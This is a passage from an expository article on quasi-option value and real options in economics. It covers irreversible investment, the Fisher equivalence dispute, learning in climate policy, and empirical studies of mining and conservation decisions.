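The planner may also have a choice between a pilot and research that leaves the land untouched. If research costs k and reveals the truth in time, waiting for it is worth 30 − k, compared with 30 − 5c for the pilot. Research is then better than a pilot on a tenth of the valley only if it costs less than $0.5 million, and better than a pilot on half the valley if it costs less than $2.5 million. A planner might therefore choose to learn by developing even when research could provide the same information. In the 2002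 survey, Mäler accepts that human activities affect the flow of new information but leaves out cases in which someone must invest in searching for it.

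## Investment theory from 1980 to 2014: real options and their relation to quasi-option value

While environmental economists debated what quasi-option value measured, economists who studied business investment reached a similar result largely on their own. A firm cannot turn a steel plant back into money, just as a planner cannot turn a reservoir back into a canyon, and both can often wait for better information before they build. The investment economists took the mathematics further because they could borrow the methods that financial traders use to price options. Their measure of the value of waiting differs from quasi-option value, although Anthony Fisher argued in 1997 that the two were the same. For the valley, one figure is four times the other.

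### Bernanke on bad news

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke set out to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. He published the theory in 1983 in the same journal as Arrow and Fisher's paper. The 1980 version cites Arrow and Fisher only in a footnote.

In Bernanke's model, an investor decides each period whether to commit to a project or wait for more information. The investor should commit only if the cost of waiting one more period, such as lost output, is greater than the expected regret from committing now. Expected regret is the probability that the next news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by what the investor would then pay to undo it. For the valley, waiting costs 15 and the expected regret is half of 40, or 20, so the planner should wait.

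As with the valley's threshold, only the bad outcome affects whether to start a project now, so the project's expected value is a poor guide to that decision. If the valley's good outcome were 600 instead of 60, developing now would be worth 295, but waiting for the news would be worth 300. Another valley, which yields 1 now and later either 18 or 2, is worth only 11, yet the planner should develop it at once. Bernanke remarked that such examples are easy to construct.

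How much to invest depends on how far new evidence could move the investor's estimate of the chance of a good result. Bernanke pictured this estimate as an urn of marbles, to which the investor adds a white marble after each good result and a black one after each bad result. If three of five marbles are white, the estimate is 60 per cent, and one bad result lowers it to 50. If 300 of 500 are white, the estimate is also 60 per cent, but one bad result hardly changes it, so this investor should invest more than the one with five marbles.

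Bernanke then imagined an economy that imports its energy from a new cartel. Nobody knows how long the cartel will last. Machines that use a lot of energy will be very productive if it collapses and barely productive if it survives, while energy-saving machines give a middling return either way. Both kinds of machine are sure to earn something, and idle resources earn nothing. Even so, risk-neutral investors may stop building for a while, because resources they put into the wrong machine are no longer available for the right one. If the cartel survives, they eventually conclude that it will last and invest what they have saved in energy-saving machines. One uncertain event can thus produce a slump in investment followed by a boom.

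### An investment as a call option

Bernanke compared the right to build a project to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder can buy the share and profit if it rises above that price, and loses only what the option cost if it falls. Stewart Myers had named similar business opportunities "real options" in 1977, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made the approach widely known.

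Pindyck (1990) uses the example of a factory to explain the analogy in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year, the price will permanently be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

On average, the factory will earn $100 now and $100 in every later year, which is worth $1,100 today. Building it now therefore gains $300. A firm that waits will build only if the price rises, in which case the factory will be worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. Because the chance of a rise is one half, the expected gain from waiting, discounted by a year, is $386. Waiting is better by $86, even though the firm gives up this year's revenue. If the factory cost less than about $642, the lost revenue would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should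 build at once.

The option-pricing method gives the same $386 without any assumption about the firm's attitude to risk. Suppose the firm can agree today to sell 8.5 widgets next year at $100 each. If the price rises to $150, the firm gains $850 from the right to build and loses $425 on the sale. If the price falls to $50, the right to build is worthless, but the firm makes $425 on the sale. Either way it ends up with $425, which is worth $386 today at the risk-free interest rate.

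This method needs a market in widgets, or in some asset whose price moves with theirs. Mäler notes in the 2002 survey he wrote with Fisher that markets for sharing risk do not exist for many natural resources. An economist can still work backwards from the later decision, as in the valley example, but Pindyck points out that no theory then determines the correct discount rate.

### A rule for when to invest

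In the widget example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. In 1986 Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel solved a harder problem, in which the project's value keeps fluctuating and the firm can invest whenever it likes. They assumed the value follows geometric Brownian motion, a random path that economists often use to model share prices. The value changes by a random percentage in each short interval, and past changes don't help predict the next one.

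The firm should invest when the project's value V first reaches the trigger

V* = I·β / (β − 1)

where I is the cost of investing and

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, and σ (sigma) is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value. The payout rate δ (delta) is the part of the yearly return that only the owner of a completed project receives, as a percentage of the project's value. For an apartment building, this is the rent after expenses. A firm that holds only the right to build does not receive this income, so δ measures the cost of waiting.

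The number β (beta) determines how heavily the firm should discount a profit that it will collect only if the project becomes more valuable. One dollar payable when the value first reaches some higher level T is worth (V/T)^β dollars today. A plan to invest at T is therefore worth

(T − I)·(V/T)^β

A higher T means a larger profit, T − I, but a longer and less certain wait for it. The plan is worth most when T equals V*.

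Suppose the interest and payout rates are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. Then r − δ is zero, σ² is 0.04 and 2r/σ² is 2, so β is ½ + √2.25 = 2. The trigger is therefore twice the cost, so a firm should not spend $100 million on a project until the project is worth $200 million.

If the project is worth $150 million today, investing now gains $50 million. A plan to wait until the project is worth $200 million is worth $100 million × (150/200)² = $56.25 million, and a plan to wait until it is worth $250 million is worth $54 million.

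| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | β | Trigger as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.4 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | 2.8 |

Pindyck considers a volatility of 20 or 30 per cent conservative for many projects, so the usual rule, to invest as soon as a project is worth more than it costs, can be badly wrong. A higher payout rate lowers the project value at which the firm should invest, because the firm forgoes more income by waiting. At a payout rate of zero the firm would never invest, and at an extremely high rate the usual rule would be nearly right. A higher interest rate raises the project value at which the firm should invest, because it reduces the present value of a cost that the firm will pay later.

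Higher volatility makes the right to invest more valuable but also gives the firm more reason to delay using it. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. But Zhao, in *Real Options and Environmental Economics*, notes that greater volatility can make a firm either more or less likely to invest. It raises the project value at which the firm is willing to invest, but a value that fluctuates more may also reach that level sooner.

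The formula assumes independent learning, meaning that the firm learns the project's value whether or not it has invested. It also assumes that no competitor can take the opportunity first and that the firm will still want to follow its plan when the time comes.

### Fisher's claim of equivalence

Dixit and Pindyck defined the value of the option to postpone, or real-option value, as what an opportunity is worth to an investor who can take it now or later, with the benefit of any news, minus what it is worth to one who must take it now or never. For Pindyck's factory it is $386 − $300 = $86, and for the valley it is 30 − 25 = 5.

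In the 1997 working paper on investment and option value, published in 2000, Fisher argued that real-option value and quasi-option value were formally equivalent. If so, environmental economists would have a "license" to use the much larger body of results on real options. Fisher put the environmental model into Dixit and Pindyck's definition, which for the valley gives

max{25, 30} − max{25, 10}

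Developing now is worth 25, waiting for the news is worth 30, and waiting without it is worth 10. Fisher reasoned that the value of developing now appeared on both sides and would cancel, leaving 30 − 10 = 20, the quasi-option value. But each side is a maximum, so the shared term doesn't cancel as it would in two sums. The larger of 25 and 30 is 30, and the larger of 25 and 10 is 25, so the difference is 5.

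Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, corrected the error. They split real-option value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what a planner would gain or lose by postponing the project without learning anything. In the valley example, postponing development without learning reduces its expected value from 25 to 10, so the pure postponement value is −15. The prospect of learning adds a quasi-option value of 20, so the real-option value, or net gain from postponing, is 5.

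Fisher published a one-page reply in the same issue. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded in it that the two values are equal only in special cases. The mistake was avoidable, since Hanemann had already written in 1989 that quasi-option value was distinct from the option value in Bernanke's theory.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, offered a partial defence, suggesting that Fisher had tacitly assumed a planner who would wait even without news. Suppose developing the valley now loses 5 in the first period instead of gaining 15, so that developing now is worth only 5. Fisher's subtraction is then max{5, 30} − max{5, 10} = 20, which does equal quasi-option value. But this compares waiting for news with waiting without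 it. Dixit and Pindyck instead compare waiting for news with a now-or-never choice, which is worth 5 here, so by their definition the real-option value is 30 − 5 = 25.

### The exact relation

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out a relation that covers every case, and published it the following year in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. It uses two further quantities. The net present value is what developing now is worth compared with never developing, or 25 for the valley. The "simple option value" is what a planner gains, without any news, from being able to develop later instead of never, or 10 for the valley. Then

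real-option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value

with two adjustments. A negative net present value counts as zero, because an investor facing a now-or-never choice could refuse the project. If the result is still negative, the real-option value is zero, because nobody has to use an option to wait.

For the valley this gives 20 + 10 − 25 = 5. If the first-period gain is 25, the sum is 20 + 10 − 35 = −5, so the real-option value is zero and the planner should develop at once. The table adds two cases in which developing now loses 5 in the first period.

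| Gain now | Later yield (even chances) | Net present value | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Real-option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 or −40 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 5 | Wait |
| 25 | 60 or −40 | 35 | 10 | 20 | 0 | Develop |
| −5 | 60 or −40 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | Wait |
| −5 | 30 or −40 | −10 | 0 | 15 | 15 | Wait |

The two option values are equal in the bottom row because a planner who will receive no new information would never develop that valley. Waiting therefore gives up no expected benefit, based on current information, and its whole value comes from learning.

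Even after the correction, Fisher was partly right that environmental economists can use the methods of real-option theory. Real-option and quasi-option analysis both compare the value of developing now with the value of waiting for more information, so they always recommend the same decision. Economists can use real-option methods where the theory's assumptions hold, but they cannot report the resulting figure as quasi-option value.

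### Choosing the right figure

A planner should wait if the real-option value is positive. If it is zero, the usual rule applies, and the planner should develop if the net present value is positive. The real-option value is also the most a planner would pay for the right to decide later. If someone offered the valley's planner a permit to develop now or never, the planner would pay up to 5 for that right.

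Quasi-option value corrects only for ignoring the prospect of new information, so it is not enough to decide whether to develop the valley. The valley's net present value of 25 exceeds its quasi-option value of 20, so an analyst who compared only these two would wrongly choose development. Traeger shows that the analyst must compare net present value with the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value, which is 30.

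*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* takes a harsher view of quasi-option value and recommends real-option value for applied work. One complaint is that quasi-option value leaves out what the project would earn now. That complaint is fair if the aim is to reach a decision. But Traeger also seems right to keep the concept because it separates what the planner gains by learning from what the planner loses by delay.

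The same paper expresses quasi-option value in financial terms as the smaller of the values of a call option and a put option (the right to sell at a fixed price). For the valley, the call is worth 30, the expected gain from developing only after good news. The put is worth 20, the expected loss the planner avoids by not developing after bad news. In the bottom row of the table, the call is worth 15 and the put is still worth 20, so quasi-option value is 15.

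The two terms are still confused. The OECD manual cites Traeger's distinction but concludes that the two concepts are the same. Its formula for "quasi-option value" is the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or of preserving for ever, whichever is greater. This is the definition of real-option value. For the valley, the manual's formula gives 5, whereas Arrow and Fisher's definition gives 20.

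Real-option value already allows for learning, so an analyst who adds quasi-option value to it counts learning twice. A firm can make a similar mistake with the trigger rule. In the example with 20 per cent volatility, the firm invests $100 million only when the project is worth $200 million, because investing uses up an option worth $100 million at that point. If the firm added the option's value again, it would wait until the project was worth $300 million. If the project starts at $150 million, that plan is worth 200 × (150/300)² = $50 million, the same as the gain from investing immediately.

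## Climate policy from the 1990s: when expected learning does not call for caution

Expecting to learn more about the damage from global warming can be a reason to emit more now. In the 1990s, several economists applied Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result to climate policy and concluded that a government that expects to learn more should cut emissions more today. The result seemed to apply because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, their damage was uncertain, and research would probably reduce the uncertainty. But Arrow and Fisher's proof covers a planner who develops all of a valley or none of it, while a government chooses how much to emit. Cutting emissions also requires equipment whose cost can't be recovered.

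### Epstein's theorem

When the choice is all or nothing, better information adds value only to waiting. But a planner who has developed half of the valley can still use the information to decide about the other half, so one must ask whether better information is worth more after a slightly smaller first step. This is harder to work out if the first step also changes the results of later choices, as when today's emissions make tomorrow's more harmful.

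Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general test. The planner chooses an amount x, receives some news, revises the probabilities and then chooses again. Let ξ (xi) stand for the revised probabilities and J(x, ξ) for the best result the planner can then expect. The slope Jₓ is the marginal value of the first choice, meaning what a slightly larger x adds to or takes from that later result. Let x* be the best first choice when the planner expects more informative news, and x** the best one when the planner expects less informative news. Then

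if Jₓ(x*, ξ) is concave in ξ, x* ≤ x**

if Jₓ(x*, ξ) is convex in ξ, x* ≥ x**

If the slope is neither concave nor convex, the direction depends on the particular news.

The proof relies on Jensen's inequality. More informative news spreads out the planner's possible later beliefs but leaves their average unchanged. A concave function has a lower average over more widely spread beliefs, so the first step looks less valuable and the planner takes a smaller one.

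The valley passes the test. Let p be the planner's revised probability of the good outcome, so that a fully developed valley is expected to yield 100p − 40. A planner who leaves some land wild will develop it later only if that figure is positive. The marginal value of developing early, leaving aside the first-period gain, is therefore

(100p − 40) − max{0, 100p − 40} = min{0, 100p − 40}

A graph of this rises and then goes flat, so it is concave. Without news, p stays at one half and the marginal value is zero. With full news, the marginal value is zero half the time and −40 the other half, so it averages −20. This average loss is the shadow tax of 20 that led the planner to develop only a quarter of the valley in the earlier example of partial development.

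Epstein proved the same result for a planner who paves farmland to build roads, as long as second-period benefits depend only on how much farmland and road there is by then. The proof also shows that news makes the planner more cautious only if it could change whether the planner regrets having paved so much or is content to keep paving. Being able to tell apart two reports that would both cause regret, or two that would both leave the planner content, has no effect on the first decision.

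Epstein's example of saving leads to a different result. A person divides wealth between three periods and, before the second, learns something about the return on further saving. Money already spent cannot be saved, so saving more is the flexible choice. But a person who expects to invest well can also afford to save less. Relative risk aversion, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, determines which motive is stronger. Better information raises saving if relative risk aversion is below one, lowers it if it is above one, and has no effect if it equals one.

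Two papers from 1984 developed these ideas. Freixas and Laffont studied problems in which the first choice limits later choices but does not otherwise affect later benefits. They showed that the irreversibility effect holds if the planner's total expected benefit rises to a single peak and then falls as the first choice increases. They also noted that the effect can reverse when the first choice affects later welfare directly. Jones and Ostroy defined flexibility for decisions that can be undone at a cost. One position is more flexible than another if it lets the planner reach every later position that the other does, whatever the planner learns and whatever the budget for moving.

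### Lasting emissions and sunk equipment

Before the climate debate, Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, had already looked at cases where the irreversible step is a failure to act. Their example was a polluted lake, whose trout may never return because another species has taken their place. They showed that an analyst who ignores learning should correct the net benefit of controlling pollution by

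(value of later news if society controls pollution now) − (value of later news if it does not)

For the valley, where preservation takes the place of control, this is 20 − 0. Fisher and Hanemann reasoned that a society that controls pollution can always start polluting again, whereas a dead lake may not recover. But a society that stops using a treatment plant does not get back the money it spent on the plant.

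Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed the irreversibility of emissions against the irreversibility of investment in pollution control. A government might reduce emissions today in case the damage turns out to be severe, or invest less in pollution control in case the damage turns out to be slight.

Suppose that in each of two periods a country can either emit or rent clean equipment for 10. Each period's emissions eventually cause damage of either 24 or nothing, with equal chances, and the country learns which before the second period. If it rents the equipment now, its expected cost is 10 + 5 = 15, because it will rent again only if it learns that emissions are harmful. If it emits now, its expected cost is 12 + 5 = 17. Without the information, the expected costs would be 20 if it rents now and 22 if it emits. Learning saves 5 in both cases, so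 it does not change the first-period decision, even though the emissions are permanent.

Suppose a country that cuts emissions now must pay 20 for equipment covering both periods. Cutting now costs 20 with or without news, and emitting now still costs 22 without news and 17 with it. The country should therefore emit now if it expects to learn and cut now if it does not. Fisher and Hanemann's correction is 0 − 5 = −5, so the prospect of learning here weakens the case for cutting now.

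Kolstad found in a 1992 three-period model that faster learning lowers first-period emissions if no control costs are sunk. If some are sunk, faster learning can raise or lower emissions. The 1996 paper reached the same general conclusion with two periods. In other work, Kolstad found that temporary emission cuts were better than permanent ones, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid both kinds of commitment.

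### Pindyck's trigger for climate policy

Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (working paper 1998, published 2000) applied the trigger rule from investment theory to the same problem. In his model, the government can pay a one-time sunk cost to end emissions of a pollutant permanently. Each ton in the environment does θ dollars of damage a year, and θ follows the same kind of random path as a share price.

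In Pindyck's example, ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs $2 billion. The discount rate is 4 per cent, 2 per cent of the pollutant decays each year, and the volatility of θ is 20 per cent. If θ were certain to stay constant, the government should act if it were $16 or more. With uncertainty, the government should wait until θ reaches $32. At a θ of $20, ending emissions at once would avoid damage with a present value of $2.5 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion, but the option to end them later is worth $0.78 billion. If volatility is 40 per cent, the government should wait until θ reaches about $60.

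If the pollutant never decayed, the government should act sooner, when θ reaches about $10.70 with certainty or $21.30 with uncertainty. The second figure is still twice the first, so in this model permanent pollution makes damage more expensive but adds no further reason to act before learning more. Pindyck's explanation is that adopting the policy commits society to the cost of cutting all future emissions, while a short delay adds only the emissions of that period. Even when the government could reduce emissions in small steps, greater uncertainty made its first reduction smaller.

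The result depends on treating the whole cost of the policy as sunk, which Pindyck admitted may be extreme. In a 1992 model by Jon Conrad, by contrast, only the pollution was irreversible, and greater volatility lowered the level of damage at which society should act. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* confirms Pindyck's solution for damage proportional to the amount of pollution, which gives the figures above, but shows that his solution for damage proportional to the square of that amount is wrong.

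### When society would like to remove carbon but cannot

The irreversibility effect may not hold even when no money is sunk in equipment. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions.

A small model shows how this can happen. Let e₁ and e₂ be emissions in two periods. Emissions are worth ae₁ − ½e₁² in the first period and e₂ − ½e₂² in the second, and they cause damage of ½x(e₁ + e₂)². The severity x is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances. Once the planner knows x and has chosen the best e₂, the harm done by one more unit of e₁ is

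x(1 + e₁)/(1 + x)

This harm rises less than proportionally with x, because a planner who learns that damage is severe will emit less in the second period, which limits the harm from emissions already in the air. The average harm over the two possible values of x is therefore less than the harm at the average x, so emitting today looks less harmful to a planner who expects to learn.

But if x is high and e₁ is large, the planner may want to take carbon out of the air, making e₂ negative. If that is impossible, e₂ stays at zero, and the harm from one more unit of e₁ becomes xe₁, which is proportional to x. This harm is therefore concave in x at first and then kinks upwards. Because it is neither concave nor convex overall, Epstein's theorem is inconclusive.

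The table shows the best first-period emissions for two values of a, the value of the first unit emitted today.

| Value of the first unit today | No learning | Learning, removal possible | Learning, removal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.045 | 0.957 |

In the first row, the planner never wants to remove carbon, so the limit on removal does not matter, and expected learning raises emissions by about 9 per cent. In the second row, the planner would want to remove carbon after bad news. If removal is impossible, expected learning lowers emissions by about 4 per cent. The irreversibility effect depends on a real chance that society will want to remove more carbon than it can.

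In 2000, Gollier, Jullien and Treich thought it unlikely that society would ever want negative emissions. Researchers have since taken the possibility seriously, and *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions* examines how best to use carbon removal alongside emissions cuts. If removal becomes cheap, this argument for caution weakens, because emissions are no longer irreversible.

In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model of warming by Maddison. For most parameter values, current abatement should be lower if better information is expected. Times Higher Education described the research as controversial and wrote that, according to the Ulphs, increasing emissions might even be beneficial. But the calculation compares a government that expects to learn with one that does not, so it does not show that governments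 should leave emissions uncontrolled. In the first row of the table, a planner who ignored damage would emit 1 unit, nearly three times as much as the planner who expects to learn.

### Prudence and risk aversion

The small model measures everything in money. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied the case where damage reduces the consumption of risk-averse people. They wanted to know whether economics supports the precautionary principle. Under that principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

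In Gollier and colleagues' model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption over two periods. Better information has two opposite effects on consumption today. The wealth effect raises it, because people who will know more can choose better later, so they expect to be better off and worry less about the future. The precautionary effect lowers it, because these people will also respond more strongly to what they learn, consuming a lot after good news and little after bad, which makes their future more variable as seen from today.

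The strength of each effect depends on the function v(c), the well-being that people get from consuming c in the second period. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, governs the wealth effect. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, governs the precautionary effect and measures how much people save when their future becomes riskier. If the uncertainty is small or has only two possible outcomes, better information lowers consumption today if and only if

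P ≥ 2A

Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, for which v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. The condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel out. Epstein found the same threshold for saving.

The condition is hard to satisfy. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that it would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds. They also proved that for any utility function outside a standard family, which includes the one above, some combinations of risk and news make expected learning a reason to consume more today, and others make it a reason to consume less.

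They then assumed that nobody can remove the toxic substance once it is there, and found that P ≥ 2A is still enough for caution in the same cases. Their simulations show how the two effects combine. The damage is either 0.8 or 1.15 per unit of the good, and a message raises the probability of one of these from 50 per cent to as much as 70 per cent. With γ = 0.5, going from no information to the most informative message lowers first-period consumption from 10 to 4 if removal is possible, and to less than 2 if it is not. With γ = 1, information has no effect until it is informative enough for the limit on removal to matter, and then it lowers consumption. With γ = 2, information raises consumption if removal is possible, but if it is not, consumption falls over part of the range and rises over another part.

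The middle case may explain why William Nordhaus and others had found that learning made little difference in their climate models. Gollier and colleagues point out that many such models set γ to one and place no limit on removal, the combination for which learning has no effect.

### The reply from Berkeley

Urvashi Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defended the 1974 result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, arguing that it holds much more widely than the critics had suggested.

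Narain and colleagues first argued that two earlier conditions for the irreversibility effect are sufficient but not necessary. Gollier and colleagues had called their condition both necessary and sufficient, and Freixas and Laffont had used an example to argue the same about theirs. Narain and colleagues changed one benefit function in that example so that Freixas and Laffont's condition still failed but the effect held. The disagreement with Gollier and colleagues is partly about what "necessary" means. Their condition is necessary if the effect has to hold for every possible risk and every kind of news, but the effect may hold without it in a particular case.

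The second point concerned a firm, studied by Epstein, that orders machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information can lead this firm to order more machines or fewer, and Epstein had treated the result as ambiguous. Narain and colleagues measured flexibility by the range of output the firm can still choose after buying its machines. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with fewer machines has the wider range, and if they cannot, a firm with more machines does. By this measure, better information always moves the firm towards flexibility. The measure is reasonable for a factory, but it preserves the irreversibility effect by letting "flexible" mean more investment in one case and less in another. A government deciding whether to emit more or less would still have to work out which choice is the flexible one.

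Narain and colleagues accepted that the effect fails in Epstein's savings problem, but they attributed this to a different feature of people's preferences. In the usual formula, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Narain and colleagues ran simulations with a formula that separates the two. They found that better information could reduce saving only when people strongly disliked uneven consumption, whether or not they were very averse to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise attributes the failure to a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which means that people are unwilling to accept less consumption in one period for more in another.

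They considered such failures special because analysts usually just add up discounted benefits over time. The small climate model above also adds up discounted benefits, yet in its first row expected learning still raises emissions. One could fairly object that a limit on removal that never binds is not a real irreversibility, but then the 1974 result does not cover such a case, and the analyst has to calculate the answer.

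Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, combined the two climate irreversibilities with the risk of a catastrophe that becomes more likely as greenhouse gases build up and would reduce well-being to zero for ever. Pindyck notes that this kind of uncertainty has very little effect, because it only raises the effective discount rate. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, concluded that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for raising or lowering emissions today, and that the right choice depends on the specific costs and benefits over time.

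## Estimates, tests and official use since the 1980s

Economists have proved many results about quasi-option value but have rarely measured it. The few estimates for real places depend heavily on assumed probabilities. There is better evidence that companies delay investing their own money until they have more information. Governments seldom estimate the monetary value of waiting, and in 2015 a US federal court allowed the Department of the Interior to lease the seabed to oil companies without doing so.

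### A wild corn plant and a tropical forest

In their 1989 paper on option value, Fisher and Hanemann calculated a figure for the habitat of the perennial wild corn from Jalisco. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, so a perennial hybrid could save them seed and preparation costs. In 1983 Fisher and Krutilla had multiplied those costs, about $150 a hectare, by the 28 million hectares of corn in the United States to get a possible saving of about $4 billion a year, which they called highly conjectural.

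Fisher and Hanemann used a simplified version of published estimates of supply and demand for American corn. In their equations, farmers begin to supply corn at a price of about $1.97 a bushel. In the best case, a new species lowers this to $1.25, and farmers and consumers together gain $6.82 billion. They assumed a 25 per cent chance of any gain, which made the expected benefit of preserving the habitat $0.763 billion. They assumed that developing the land would bring a benefit of at most $7 billion, with a 90 per cent chance of a positive benefit, which made the expected benefit of development $3.111 billion.

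Development therefore looks four times as valuable on average, but quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion. The planner should develop the habitat now only if first-period returns from development exceed those from preservation by at least that much. About nine tenths of quasi-option value comes from the cases in which the new corn succeeds, and the rest from the chance that development would lose money. If the chance of a useful corn were 10 per cent instead of 25, quasi-option value would be about $0.15 billion.

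Fisher and Hanemann called the example partly hypothetical. Biologists would have to survey the area before anyone could guess at real probabilities. They also admitted to "cheating", because a botanical search had already found the plant, and suggested reading the figure as the option value in 1976, the year before the discovery.

They also proposed asking planners directly what they would pay for the information, on condition that the site stays undeveloped until it arrives. Without that condition, the valley's planner would answer 5 instead of 20.

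The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* lists a handful of other studies. In one, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's forests justified conserving more of them. But quasi-option value mattered considerably less than the forests' benefits to the rest of the world and how fast their value will rise as forests become scarcer. An earlier study by Albers and colleagues is consistent with this, though the OECD sees too little evidence to generalize. Krutilla's case for preserving Hells Canyon also depended on the rising value of wilderness.

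### Minerals that keep their value underground

The valley's planner gives up 15 by waiting, but Costello and Kolstad (2015) argue in *Mining with Environmental Risk* that delay can cost much less when the resource is a mineral. They rely on a rule the economist Harold Hotelling derived in 1931. Owners would leave ore in the ground if they expected the profit per ton to grow faster than other investments, and would dig it up at once if they expected slower growth. In a market with both present and future production, the profit per ton should therefore rise at the discount rate.

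Costello and Kolstad illustrate this with a fable. A kingdom finds gold that would bring a profit of 50 billion cubits. There is a 1 per cent chance that mining would do 51 billion cubits of damage, and the kingdom will not learn for decades whether it would. Mining now is worth 50 − 0.51 = 49.49 billion on average. If the profit never grew, decades of discounting would make waiting much worse than mining now. But if the profit grows at the discount rate, its present value stays at 50 billion, so waiting loses nothing to discounting. A kingdom that waits can mine in the 99 per cent of cases without damage and refuse in the rest, which is worth 49.5 billion on average. Waiting is therefore better, though only by 10 million cubits.

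If the valley's 15 came from a mineral of this kind, the planner could collect it in the second period without losing any value. Waiting for the news would then be worth half of 75, or 37.5, compared with 25 for developing now.

Costello and Kolstad conclude that any uncertainty about environmental damage can justify delaying mining, even if the expected damage is low. The argument is strongest for a mine that is only just worth operating. Suppose ore sells for 100, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and such a mine has costs of 60. Its owner loses nothing by waiting a year if profit rises by 5 per cent, from 40 to 42, which means next year's price must be 102. At that price, the profit of a mine with costs of 20 rises from 80 to 82, or 2.5 per cent, so its owner loses by waiting. Costello and Kolstad also show that if every owner has a reason to wait for information, prices rise more slowly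 than Hotelling's rule predicts.

The proposed Pebble mine in Alaska prompted their work. The site has a huge deposit of gold, copper and molybdenum and is near a major salmon fishery. Federal officials moved to restrict the mine in 2014, proposed lifting their objections in 2017 and moved against it again in 2021, with the ore still in the ground each time.

### Students, a lake and copper mines

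In the laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger had students choose a portfolio first and make an investment decision later. They varied how much information the students could expect between the two choices. The students kept more flexibility when they expected more information, as Henry's irreversibility effect predicts. In a companion article in the *Revue économique*, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) suggested that the effect is compatible with behaviour that does not maximise expected utility, so people may keep their options open without making the calculation that the theory assumes. The effect predicts only the direction of the response, so these results don't show that anyone valued the information correctly.

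In a survey described by the OECD, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about paying to improve the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. Anyone who committed at once gave up the chance to spend another year learning what cleaner water would be worth to them. The compensation they implicitly required for losing that chance was more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay. This is a large share, but the sample was small and the payments were hypothetical.

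Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, studied actual decisions by Canadian copper mining companies about when to invest in new capacity and how much to build. In their model, the copper price follows the same kind of random path as in the trigger rule. A company can choose any scale and technology before it invests, but it can't change either afterwards. It then runs the mine at full capacity until the ore is gone, because closing and reopening a mine is expensive. A deposit of 10 million tons, mined at 500,000 tons a year, would last 20 years.

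Harchaoui and Lasserre estimated the copper price that should trigger an investment and how large that investment should be, then tested whether the companies' decisions matched these estimates. They rejected the usual net-present-value rule and found that option theory explained both the size and the timing of the investments well. In the published version (Harchaoui and Lasserre 2001), they also simulated a copper price that tends to return to its long-run average, and the results suggested that their conclusion did not depend on the type of random path assumed for the price.

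Their model treats the copper price as the only uncertainty and ignores the time it takes to build a mine. Ignoring construction time may matter, because uncertainty can encourage investment when projects are large and slow to build, as Marmer and Slade (2018) point out in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, a study of American copper mines. A company that waits for a high price before it starts building may not finish the mine before the price falls.

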